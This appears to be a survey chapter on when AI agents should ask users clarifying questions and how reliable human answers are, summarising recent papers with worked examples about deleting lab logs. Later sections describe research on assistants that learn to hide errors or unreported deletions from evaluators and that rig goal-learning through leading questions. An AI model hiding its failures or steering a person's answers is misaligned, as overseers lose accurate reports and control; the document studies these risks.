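An agent's wrong assumption is harder to spot in a long, well-referenced report than when it leads the agent to delete the wrong file. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the literature and write such reports. They took complete research questions and removed technical terms, stated preferences, limits on scope, or all three. Another language model then scored each report from 0 to 1 on how well it met the original request. These are the results on one set of questions with all three kinds of detail removed.

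| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing | Score, complete question | Score, vague question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.791 | 0.294 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.840 | 0.334 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.610 | 0.215 |

One question concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Yet for the two agents whose references Wen and colleagues could check, the cited documents supported the claims about as often as before, so a reader who checked them would have found no more mistakes than usual.

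In three of four comparisons, reports lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice the gap. Stating the assumption may not have caused the greater loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed mainly the worst gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong. There was also no user to correct a wrong assumption or answer a question. This presumably lowered GPT-5.4's scores when it asked one, since a question without a reply leads to no report.

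### Rewarding a question for its answer

A prompt that lets a model choose between asking and answering doesn't make it choose well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B such a prompt and tested it on questions about financial tables. The model asked for clarification on 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones, and after training on example conversations it never asked.

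CIGAsk adds reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a request and training makes the better attempts more likely. In the paper's example, a user wants "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that has figures for 2018 and 2019. She means 2019, so the right answer is 73,260. An attempt earns reward for three things.

The first is the final answer, which scores between 0 and 1 for its overlap with the right one.

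The second is the usefulness of each question. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the right answer *y* with and without the user's reply:

*G* = ln *P*(*y* | conversation with the reply) − ln *P*(*y* | conversation without the reply)

CIGAsk limits *G* to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3. Unlike the information gain used to choose a question in advance, *G* is calculated from one actual reply and the known right answer, so it is available only in training.

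The third is a bonus or penalty for the decision to ask:

| | Asked | Didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the frozen model initially gives 73,260 a probability of 0.2. The assistant asks, "Which period are you asking about?", the user replies that she means the end of 2019, and the probability rises to 0.8. Then *G* is ln 4 = 1.39, and the question earns 0.42. If the assistant asks for "more context" instead, the user just repeats her request. The probability rises to 0.22, *G* is ln 1.1 = 0.10, and the question earns 0.03.

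CIGAsk makes five attempts at each request. For each attempt, it adds the answer score to the bonus. It then compares the totals by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.

| Attempt | Answer | Bonus | Total | Compared with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the year, answers correctly | 1 | +0.3 | 1.3 | +1.57 |
| Asks for more context, answers wrongly | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | −0.07 |
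| Guesses wrongly | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.05 |
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.05 |
| Guesses correctly | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | +0.59 |

It compares the rewards for usefulness separately. With only two questions in the group, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, and these are added only where the model wrote the question. Asking for the year therefore ends up at +2.57 and asking for more context at −1.07, so training makes the first question more likely and the second less likely, although both received the same bonus. If only one of the five attempts had asked a question, that question would have received no separate credit for usefulness, because there would have been no other question to compare it with.

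The bonus keeps the model from always asking or never asking. If it always asks, it loses 0.3 on every clear request, and if it never asks, it loses 0.3 on every ambiguous one. Asking scores 0.6 more than not asking on an ambiguous request and 0.3 less on a clear one, so a missed question lowers the reward twice as much as a needless one.

| Reward for asking | Asked, ambiguous requests | Asked, clear requests | Answer score |
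|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and bonus | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Usefulness only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The copy that measures the usefulness of the model's questions also has to stay frozen. When Li and colleagues used the model in training instead, the measure changed as the model did. CIGAsk's answer score fell to 0.607, and it asked about only 23.3% of the ambiguous requests.

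The trained model asks about 26% of clear requests, and because 84% of the requests in this data set are clear, about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. It asked less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on, where its rates were 5.6% and 9.4%.

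The method also needs someone to label every training request as ambiguous or clear and to supply the right answer. This is easy when the answer is a figure in a table, but for the log instruction, the developer would have to decide in advance which files the imaginary researcher wants to keep. Another language model, GPT-4o, played the user in training and testing, with a precisely defined goal.

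### Letting silence score zero

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, do without the labels. They train a small model, with 1.7 billion weights, to watch another agent at work and decide after each of its actions whether to put a question to the user. Its reward is the change in the log-probability of the user's true goal, averaged over the length of the goal's description *g*:

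*R* = [ ln *P*(*g* | conversation, question, reply) − ln *P*(*g* | conversation) ] / length of *g*

If the model asks nothing, the conversation stays the same and *R* is zero. A question scores above zero if the reply reveals part of the goal, but a pointless question can score below zero because an irrelevant exchange makes the goal harder to predict. The model therefore does best to ask only when the reply is likely to be useful.

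In training, Deng and colleagues' simulated user reveals information only when a question is specific and relevant. If it had replied to "Can you tell me more?" by explaining everything, the model would have learned to ask that every time.

They trained the model on customer-service tasks for a shop and tested it with five different agents on new shop tasks and on airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. With a larger model that lacked this training, the average was 2.6 questions per task and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. The test was small, with each airline task counting for two percentage points. In the weakest setting they examined closely, there was little left to gain from asking. That agent solved 18% of tasks when given the user's full intentions from the start and 17.8% with the trained questioner, so most of its failures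 had some other cause.

Deng and colleagues let the model in training measure its own progress. The same choice hurt CIGAsk badly, but Deng and colleagues' rewards rose steadily. Nobody has compared this choice with the alternative on the same tasks. Their reward also leaves out the user's time, so asking a question that helps a little always scores higher than not asking. The cost-benefit rule would compare that small gain with the interruption.

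### Questions the user can answer

A question is wasted if the user can't answer it, as with the garbled file f6. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with agents that repair software from users' bug reports. They rewrote the reports to leave out various kinds of information, and the agents' success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error, such as the message the program printed, seemed to matter most, although the estimates for the different kinds of information overlapped.

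They then trained a model with eight billion weights, CLARITI, to write a set of questions before the agent starts. Its reward is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions that the report hasn't already answered
- the share that are neither generic nor near-copies of one another
- the share whose answers appear in the full report, which stands in for what the user knows
- the average importance of the information requested

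A set that fails an early check gets no reward. Because the scores are shares and averages, adding weak questions to the set lowers them. If the user can answer two of three questions, the third score is 0.67. Adding two questions that she can't answer lowers it to 0.4.

The test used 250 reports with information removed. For one about stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI's questions requested screenshots, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces were explicit characters or the typesetting program had inserted them, which few users could answer.

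| Who wrote the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by just three reports, so the meaningful difference is in how many questions they ask. Users could answer only about 37% of either model's questions, or roughly one useful answer per task for CLARITI and two for GPT-5.

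Without the third score, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions lower success by cluttering the agent's instructions. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain a 12-point drop in success.

CLARITI's reward discourages asking too many questions, but it less clearly teaches the model when to ask none. In one case where all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable, CLARITI asked none, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues regard as a by-product of the reward. Every report in the test was missing information, so the results can't show whether CLARITI would refrain from asking questions when a report is complete.

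### What developers tell assistants to do

A developer can also affect how often a model asks questions by adding a sentence to its instructions. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was in a live session, waiting to answer, or that she was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs when told the user was waiting, 124 when told she was busy, and 186 when given neither sentence.

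The agent's average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points with the busy user's replies, 23.3 points in the standard case, with no sentence about the user, and 25.6 points with the waiting user's replies. The agent asked 62 more questions in the standard case than with the busy user, and these added about 0.11 points each. It asked another 80 with the waiting user, which added only about 0.03 points each. The agent seems to have dropped its least useful questions first, as one would want, but some of those it dropped for the busy user were worth asking.

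The companies that build the largest assistants have published general rules for when to ask. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, direct an assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. The assistant should usually make an attempt and state its assumptions, but ask first if a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, addresses long tasks in which waiting for a person wastes time. Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and continuing in the meantime, or making choices that people can see and reverse. It should take special care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

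Under either rule, an assistant that noticed the question about f3, the cited log, should ask before permanently deleting the log, and could move it to a trash folder in the meantime. Neither rule helps an assistant that doesn't notice the question, such as the agents in AM-Bench that broke unstated constraints without having any doubts.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined real-world sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This suggests that coding agents do ask, and more readily than the models that answered Su and Cardie's factual questions. But it doesn't show how often an agent should have asked and didn't, because a session log doesn't record what the user meant.

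Users may also be unable to say what they mean until they have seen a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues collected three junior researchers' conversations with DR Tulu over two weeks. The junior researchers rewrote their questions when an answer disappointed them, and in 176 of 203 cases the final version added information missing from the first, most often a limit on scope. Asking about scope at the start would have made some of these attempts unnecessary, but the researchers may have needed others to find out what they wanted to know.

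### Asking the author of a rule

Many instructions come from someone who isn't in the conversation. Suppose a laboratory's written policy is "Assistants may delete old experiment logs." If the policy is unclear, each assistant has to interpret it or ask its own user, and different users will give different answers. It makes more sense to find the unclear clause beforehand and ask whoever wrote it.

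*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) treats the rules that developers write for language models much as lawyers treat statutes. A panel of models judges whether responses in many realistic conversations comply with a rule, and the rule is considered ambiguous if the models disagree. The method then rewords the rule to reduce disagreement. It can also give the models principles of interpretation like those courts use. Both approaches made the panel's judgments more consistent on 5,000 scenarios.

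*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 leading models on generated situations in which a model has to trade one value against another, and found more than 70,000 in which the responses diverged significantly. Strong divergence tended to indicate a problem in the written specification, such as conflicting principles or an ambiguous passage. But some of the divergence comes from differences in training between companies rather than from the wording of any one document.

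Rewording a rule until the models agree is risky without consulting its author. The panel might settle on "delete any log older than 30 days", which is clear but would delete f3, a cited log. Agreement is easy to measure, but only the author can say whether the models have agreed on what she meant. It would be safer to show her f3, explain that some models would delete it and others would keep it, and ask her to decide. Her answer would settle the matter for everyone in the laboratory, but the question would come up only if at least one model interpreted the policy as sparing cited logs.

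## Whether human answers stay reliable in unfamiliar situations

An assistant that asks a researcher only where its interpretations of her goal disagree will rarely ask about ordinary log files. It will mostly ask about unusual ones, such as a log cited in a report or one from an experiment that is still running, and she has the least practice judging those.

Suppose 95% of the files are ordinary, and she misjudges 2% of those and 20% of the unusual ones. A developer who tests her on a random sample will find that she is wrong 2.9% of the time. If the assistant relies on that figure and starts with two equally likely readings, a single answer about an unusual file will make it 97% sure which reading is right, when it should be only 80% sure.

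Her answers can go wrong for different reasons, which need different remedies. She may answer differently from one day to the next, or not know something important about the file. The assistant's question may have swayed her, or she may have no view on the matter.

### Answers that change from day to day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients, three easy to choose between and three hard, appeared twice in every session, arranged differently each time to make them harder to recognise.

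In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time.

On the easy pairs, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the hard pairs they did so 86% to 88% of the time, and only five of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six. The hard-pair figures slightly overstate consistency, because someone who decided by tossing a coin 20 times would still make her more frequent choice about 59% of the time.

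Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used those weights to score the patients. The smaller the gap between the two patients' scores, the less stable the choice. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes either. Participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change fewer than 2% of them. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the pair above.

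Close decisions reveal the most about how a person weighs one thing against another, so a system that looks for informative questions will ask about them. The usual model of human answers allows for extra mistakes on close decisions but assumes that the person's weights stay the same.

Boerstler and colleagues doubt this. They trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and applied it to all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of the pairs. Models of two different people agreed almost as often, on 73.4%. Some disagreement is inevitable when a model has only 60 answers to learn from, so they repeated the exercise with an imaginary participant who always followed one fixed rule. Those models agreed on 88.6%.

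The paper takes the nine-point gap as evidence that people change how they decide. The gap could also arise because real participants made mistakes on close decisions, while the imaginary participant never did. The participants were paid volunteers with nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might well be more consistent.

Some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people consider two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but asked a higher price to sell the second. Their choices and prices ranked the bets in opposite orders, so a system that asked for comparisons would learn a different goal than one that asked for prices.

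In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that people in an unfamiliar setting develop their preferences as they make choices, so their first few answers may not match their later ones. They simulated how this affects a system that chooses its questions. Each simulated person judged options by a weighted sum of features, and the weights changed once, at question 10, 20 or 30. One learner chose questions by information gain, another chose the comparison whose answer it predicted with the least certainty, and a third chose at random.

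Before the change, both active learners were more accurate than the random one. With five features, the information-gain learner often regained its lead within 10 or 20 questions of the change. With ten features and a late change, both active learners did no better than the random one for the rest of the run, and sometimes did worse. Active learners choose each question based on earlier answers, and those answers no longer described the person.

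Random errors in the answers did less harm. As long as the weights stayed fixed, choosing questions by information gain still worked better than choosing them at random, even with a lot of noise. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, active learning had almost no advantage. So it matters whether the kidney participants made slips or changed their weights, but the study of real people can't distinguish the two.

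### Facts the person can't see

A perfectly consistent person can still give the wrong answer if she doesn't know what happened. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a system learns from feedback given by people who can't see everything that happened. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A user who sees no error doesn't know whether the installation failed. If she tends to assume it worked, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

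The same can happen with the logs. Suppose the researcher rates the assistant's work after reading its report. Clearing out the folder is worth 10 points to her if the cited logs survive and −10 if one is lost. If the report doesn't mention cited logs, she thinks there is a 90% chance they are safe, so she values the result at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

| What the assistant does | True value | Her estimate |
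|---|---|---|
| Deletes a cited log and reports it | −10 | −10 |
| Deletes a cited log and doesn't report it | −10 | 8 |
| Keeps the cited logs and doesn't mention them | 10 | 8 |
| Keeps them and makes her read a list that proves it | 9 | 9 |

The second and third rows look identical to her, so the assistant can't learn from her ratings to prefer the third. She rates the fourth highest, although reading the list wastes a little of her time.

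In symbols, let *G*(*s*) be the true value of what happened, *s*, and let *B*(*s*′ | *o*) be the probability she gives to each possibility *s*′ after seeing *o*. Her estimate is

*G*obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *o*) *G*(*s*′)

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened. The overestimation error is *G*obs(*s*) − *G*(*s*) when that is positive, and the underestimation error is *G*(*s*) − *G*obs(*s*) when that is positive. In the second row she overestimates by 18 points, and in the third she underestimates by 2.

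With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours whatever behaviour makes *G*obs highest. Lang and colleagues prove that if this behaviour isn't truly the best, the system must be making its results look better than they are (*deceptive inflation*), accepting worse results to make a good impression (*overjustification*), or both. The proof assumes that what the person sees depends only on what happened, not on chance.

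Asking more people doesn't help if they all rely on the same source. Suppose everyone in the laboratory has reading C in mind, which keeps f4 because its experiment is still running. But the laboratory's database wrongly lists the experiment as finished, so people say "delete". The assistant can see that the experiment is running, so it takes their answers as evidence against reading C.

If the database is wrong about 8% of running experiments, and each person also independently makes a mistake one time in ten, a single "delete" should multiply the odds against reading C by 5.5. Five "delete" answers should multiply them by about 12.5, and further agreement can't raise that factor, because everyone may have read the same wrong entry. An assistant that treated the five answers as independent would multiply the odds by 9⁵, or 59,049, and would drop C, the only reading that protects running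 experiments.

The assistant mistakes a false belief about an experiment for information about what people want. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling what the person believes she is looking at and treating her feedback as a judgment of that. In one of their examples, an evaluator rates pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. None of the other pieces has one, so her ratings are equally consistent with a goal that rewards vulnerabilities and one that forbids them.

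Suppose valid code is worth 4 points to her and a vulnerability is worth −10. She misses the hidden vulnerability, so she gives that code a 4. If the system also shows her valid code with an obvious vulnerability, she gives it −6. A system that accounts for what she noticed can subtract 4 from −6 and correctly value a vulnerability at −10. A system that assumes she noticed both vulnerabilities has to fit a single value to both ratings, and the best fit is −5.

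So one extra case can make up for a mistaken rating without anyone correcting it, but only if the system knows which features matter to the evaluator and which ones she saw. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify this exactly. They propose, but haven't tested, using a large pretrained model to supply a set of features and beliefs broad enough to include the evaluator's own. Lang and colleagues show that even with a perfect model of her beliefs, in some realistic cases several goals would still fit all of her feedback.

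### Answers that the question produces

The assistant also chooses how to word its question, and the wording can change the answer. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the researcher means reading D, which spares cited logs. She answers correctly if the assistant asks whether to keep or delete a cited log, but if it asks whether to clear out the remaining clutter, she says yes 80% of the time even when she means D.

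If the assistant takes her answers at face value, the neutral question raises D's probability to 100% a quarter of the time and lowers it to zero otherwise, for an average of 25%. With the question about clutter, the average is 5%. The assistant can therefore make D less likely by how it words the question, without learning anything about what she wants.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. They call the learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't steer it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. In the logs example, this means the average probability of D has to stay at 25% whichever question the assistant asks. They call the process *uninfluenceable* if it works by learning facts about the environment, such as what the researcher meant when she gave the instruction. They prove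 that an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

The assistant can meet this standard by allowing for the effect of its wording. The researcher says yes to the question about clutter 95% of the time. If the assistant knows how easily that question sways her, a yes lowers the probability of D only to 21%, while a no raises it to 100%, and the average is again 25%. The leading question now provides only 0.11 bits of information, compared with 0.81 for the neutral one, so an assistant that chooses questions by information gain has no reason to ask it. But this depends on an accurate model of how each wording affects her, and an assistant that underestimates the effect can still rig the answer unintentionally.

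Armstrong and colleagues identify other problems with learning processes that an agent can influence. The agent may refuse to learn, for instance by not asking about cited logs in case the answer makes its job harder. It may also choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every goal it is considering. For example, an assistant might spend an hour writing a persuasive message before it deletes f3, when deleting the file immediately would have been better under all four readings because it would have saved the hour.

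The order in which things are shown can also influence people's answers, even when the question is worded neutrally. If the assistant shows the researcher ten worthless logs and then f3, she may say "delete" out of habit. Boerstler and colleagues changed the order of the patients and their features between showings, which keeps one arrangement from biasing all the answers. However, the reordering itself may have caused some of the changes of mind they recorded.

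### Cases nobody has a view on

Suppose the laboratory installs new software that splits logs into pieces shared between experiments. One piece now belongs to a failed run, a cited result and an experiment still in progress. The researcher has never had to decide whether a piece like this counts as an old log. She will probably answer if the assistant asks, but she won't be reporting a preference she already had.

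In the AXRP interview, Stuart Armstrong argues that human values generally come in pieces that apply to the situations people have lived in or imagined, and that these pieces often contradict one another when someone tries to extend them to new situations. He doesn't think there is a true essence of human value for an AI to find.

Armstrong also thinks that people can extend a value well without one. His example is the line in the American Declaration of Independence about all men being created equal, which he connects fairly directly to votes for women. This extension contradicts what the authors intended. If asked in 1776 whether the line gave women the vote, they would probably have said no, and a system that treated their answer as final would have missed what Armstrong considers a successful extension.

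Asking more questions helps when a person has a preference that she hasn't mentioned. If she has no preference, the average of 20 answers may reflect only how the assistant phrased the questions. An observer may not be able to tell these two people apart. A participant in the kidney study who chose each patient half the time may have been torn between them, or may not have minded which one she picked. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients care about the choice even if the person deciding is indifferent.

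### What each remedy can fix

Participants in the kidney study had to pick a patient every time. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that systems should allow for indecision, and the simplest way is to let people say "I don't know". Suppose the researcher guesses on about 40% of the unusual files and gets half of those wrong, which gives the 20% error rate from earlier. If she said "I don't know" whenever she would have guessed, all her remaining answers would be right. If she recognised only half of her guesses, she would still answer for 80% of the unusual files and get 12.5% of those answers wrong.

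This answer differs from "about equal" because it may mean only that she can't read the file. It is also the honest reply when she has no settled view. But it doesn't help with the database error, because she has no reason to doubt the database.

Splitting the question works better there. The assistant can ask, "If an experiment is still running, should I keep its logs?" and check for itself whether the experiment is running. The researcher then only has to say what she wants, so the wrong entry in the database no longer matters. But the assistant would have to know that her answer depends on whether the experiment is running, which again requires having the right features on its list.

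Splitting a question into parts can also distort the answer. Keswani and colleagues give the example of someone who cares more about a patient's dependants if the patient is young. A system that asks about age and dependants separately and adds up the answers will miss this. In their simulations, active learning lost its advantage when preferences contained many such interactions between factors and the learner assumed there were none.

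An explanation supplies a missing fact more directly, such as "The database lists this experiment as finished, but it is writing to the log now." Merker and colleagues found that short explanations helped people teach a robot. However, the assistant decides what to explain. It could mention that f3 takes up a lot of space and leave out the citation without saying anything false. An explanation therefore makes the researcher less likely to answer from ignorance, but it also lets the assistant influence her answer unless someone else decides what the explanation has to mention.

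A system could also estimate how reliable each person is and weight her answers accordingly. This seems worthwhile because individual stability on the hard pairs in the kidney study ranged from 50% to 100%. An answer from someone who is right 95% of the time shifts the odds between two readings by a factor of 19, while three agreeing answers from people who are each right 60% of the time shift them by a factor of only 3.4.

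Reliability in unfamiliar situations is hard to measure. Developers often check people with questions whose answers are already known, but those are mostly familiar cases, on which nearly everyone does well. Participants' answers to the easy kidney pairs would have barely helped predict whose answers were unstable on the hard ones. Repeating hard questions measures consistency, but a person who trusts a wrong database can give the same wrong answer every time.

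Asking several people can average out their individual slips, but not a mistake they share. They may also disagree because they want different things. In the hard kidney pair described earlier, 53% of choices went to the first patient, and individual participants went against their own usual choice about 14% of the time. A split that close is weak grounds for claiming a majority view. Following even a clear majority can override a minority that cares much more about the outcome.

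Evidence that giving people more time makes their answers more stable is mixed. Participants in the kidney study took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so telling people to slow down may not help. But this is only a correlation, and hard decisions would take longer anyway. Waiting overnight is also different from thinking for a few more seconds. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating important questions on different days, and the assistant could then show the researcher both of her answers and ask which one she stands by.

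Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some of a person's first answers or giving more weight to recent ones. This would suit someone who is still working out what she thinks, but it would waste good answers from someone whose preferences were stable all along. The approach therefore requires knowing in advance which kind of person is answering.

The assistant can also leave the file alone. This is the only remedy that helps with all four problems, because a log that is still on the disk can be dealt with once there is a better answer. It depends on recognising that the case is unusual and having an option that does little harm. Waiting would not work for the kidney, which will soon be useless to both patients.

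### Whether familiar cases could be enough

Even if people's answers about unfamiliar cases are doubtful, one argument holds that no algorithm can guarantee safety by asking them only about familiar cases and working out the rest itself.

Take a question with a definite answer, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. People label a limited number of easy cases. Now suppose there is an algorithm that can turn these labels, together with a machine's model of the world, into a program that answers the question elsewhere. The algorithm comes with two guarantees:

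- **Safety.** The program says "yes" only when the true answer is yes.
- **Generalisation.** The program always gets some cases right that nobody has labelled.

Someone could then add the newly settled cases to the labelled ones, run the algorithm again, and repeat this until no unsettled cases were left. A finite number of answers about familiar situations would settle every unfamiliar situation.

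That seems too good to be true, because the right way to extend a concept can depend on what people care about. Imagine that a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy but soon starves, because its body can't use any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if the surgeon did the same to the diamond, and rotating either one is harmless. To know that mirroring matters for the dog but not the diamond, the program would need to know what people value in each, and the labels on the easy cases don't contain that information. Proponents of this argument conclude that no algorithm can offer both guarantees, though they concede that they don't have a formal proof.

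One objection is that progress can continue forever without covering every case. Suppose a program can handle any log up to 60 days old, and each round raises that limit by a day. It would keep settling new cases without ever learning anything about cited logs. The argument can avoid this problem by requiring each round to settle a fixed share of the remaining cases. At 10% a round, less than 1% would be left after 44 rounds.

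Other critics say that feeding the program's guesses back in adds no information, because the guesses come from the original labels, and that it treats guesses as if they were as good as human answers. If each round has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is 37%. Running several programs and accepting only the answers they all agree on would help if their mistakes were independent, but programs trained on the same labels can make the same mistake.

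This objection is right about repetition, but it doesn't answer the main question, which is how much the original labels imply. The rounds might just be a slow way of working out what those labels already imply, and counting rounds doesn't measure how much that is.

A simpler version of the argument, without the rounds, starts with two possible worlds in which people give the same labels to all the easy cases but the right answer to some new case differs. A program given only the labels can't determine which world it is in, so if it must never be wrong, it has to decline to answer. The new case is then a disagreement point, and the program is like a KWIK learner that outputs "I don't know". One objection is that this argument would make all learning impossible, since the labels "cat" and "dog" on photographs could always have meant something else, yet people pick up one another's concepts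 from a few examples. The objection shows that learning from a few examples usually works, but not that anyone can guarantee it will.

The strongest challenge is that the argument starts with only cases that have a definite answer but later includes the dog, where the meaning of "healthy" depends on what the owner wants. If such cases are left out, it is much less surprising that a program could settle the others. The program could answer "ambiguous" for the excluded cases, and a system that had to protect the diamond could choose a plan that plainly kept it in the vault. The system would never need to decide whether a diamond that someone had taken apart and rebuilt was the same diamond.

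This is the same policy as leaving the doubtful log on the disk, and it has the same weakness, because the program must first detect that a case is doubtful. A program that has only the labels would find nothing doubtful about the mirrored dog. Asking the owner may not help either. If she has never heard that molecules can be left-handed or right-handed, she will look at a lively, well-formed animal and say that it is healthy. She would give a more useful answer if the program told her what the dog could no longer eat, but it would first have to work out that food was relevant.
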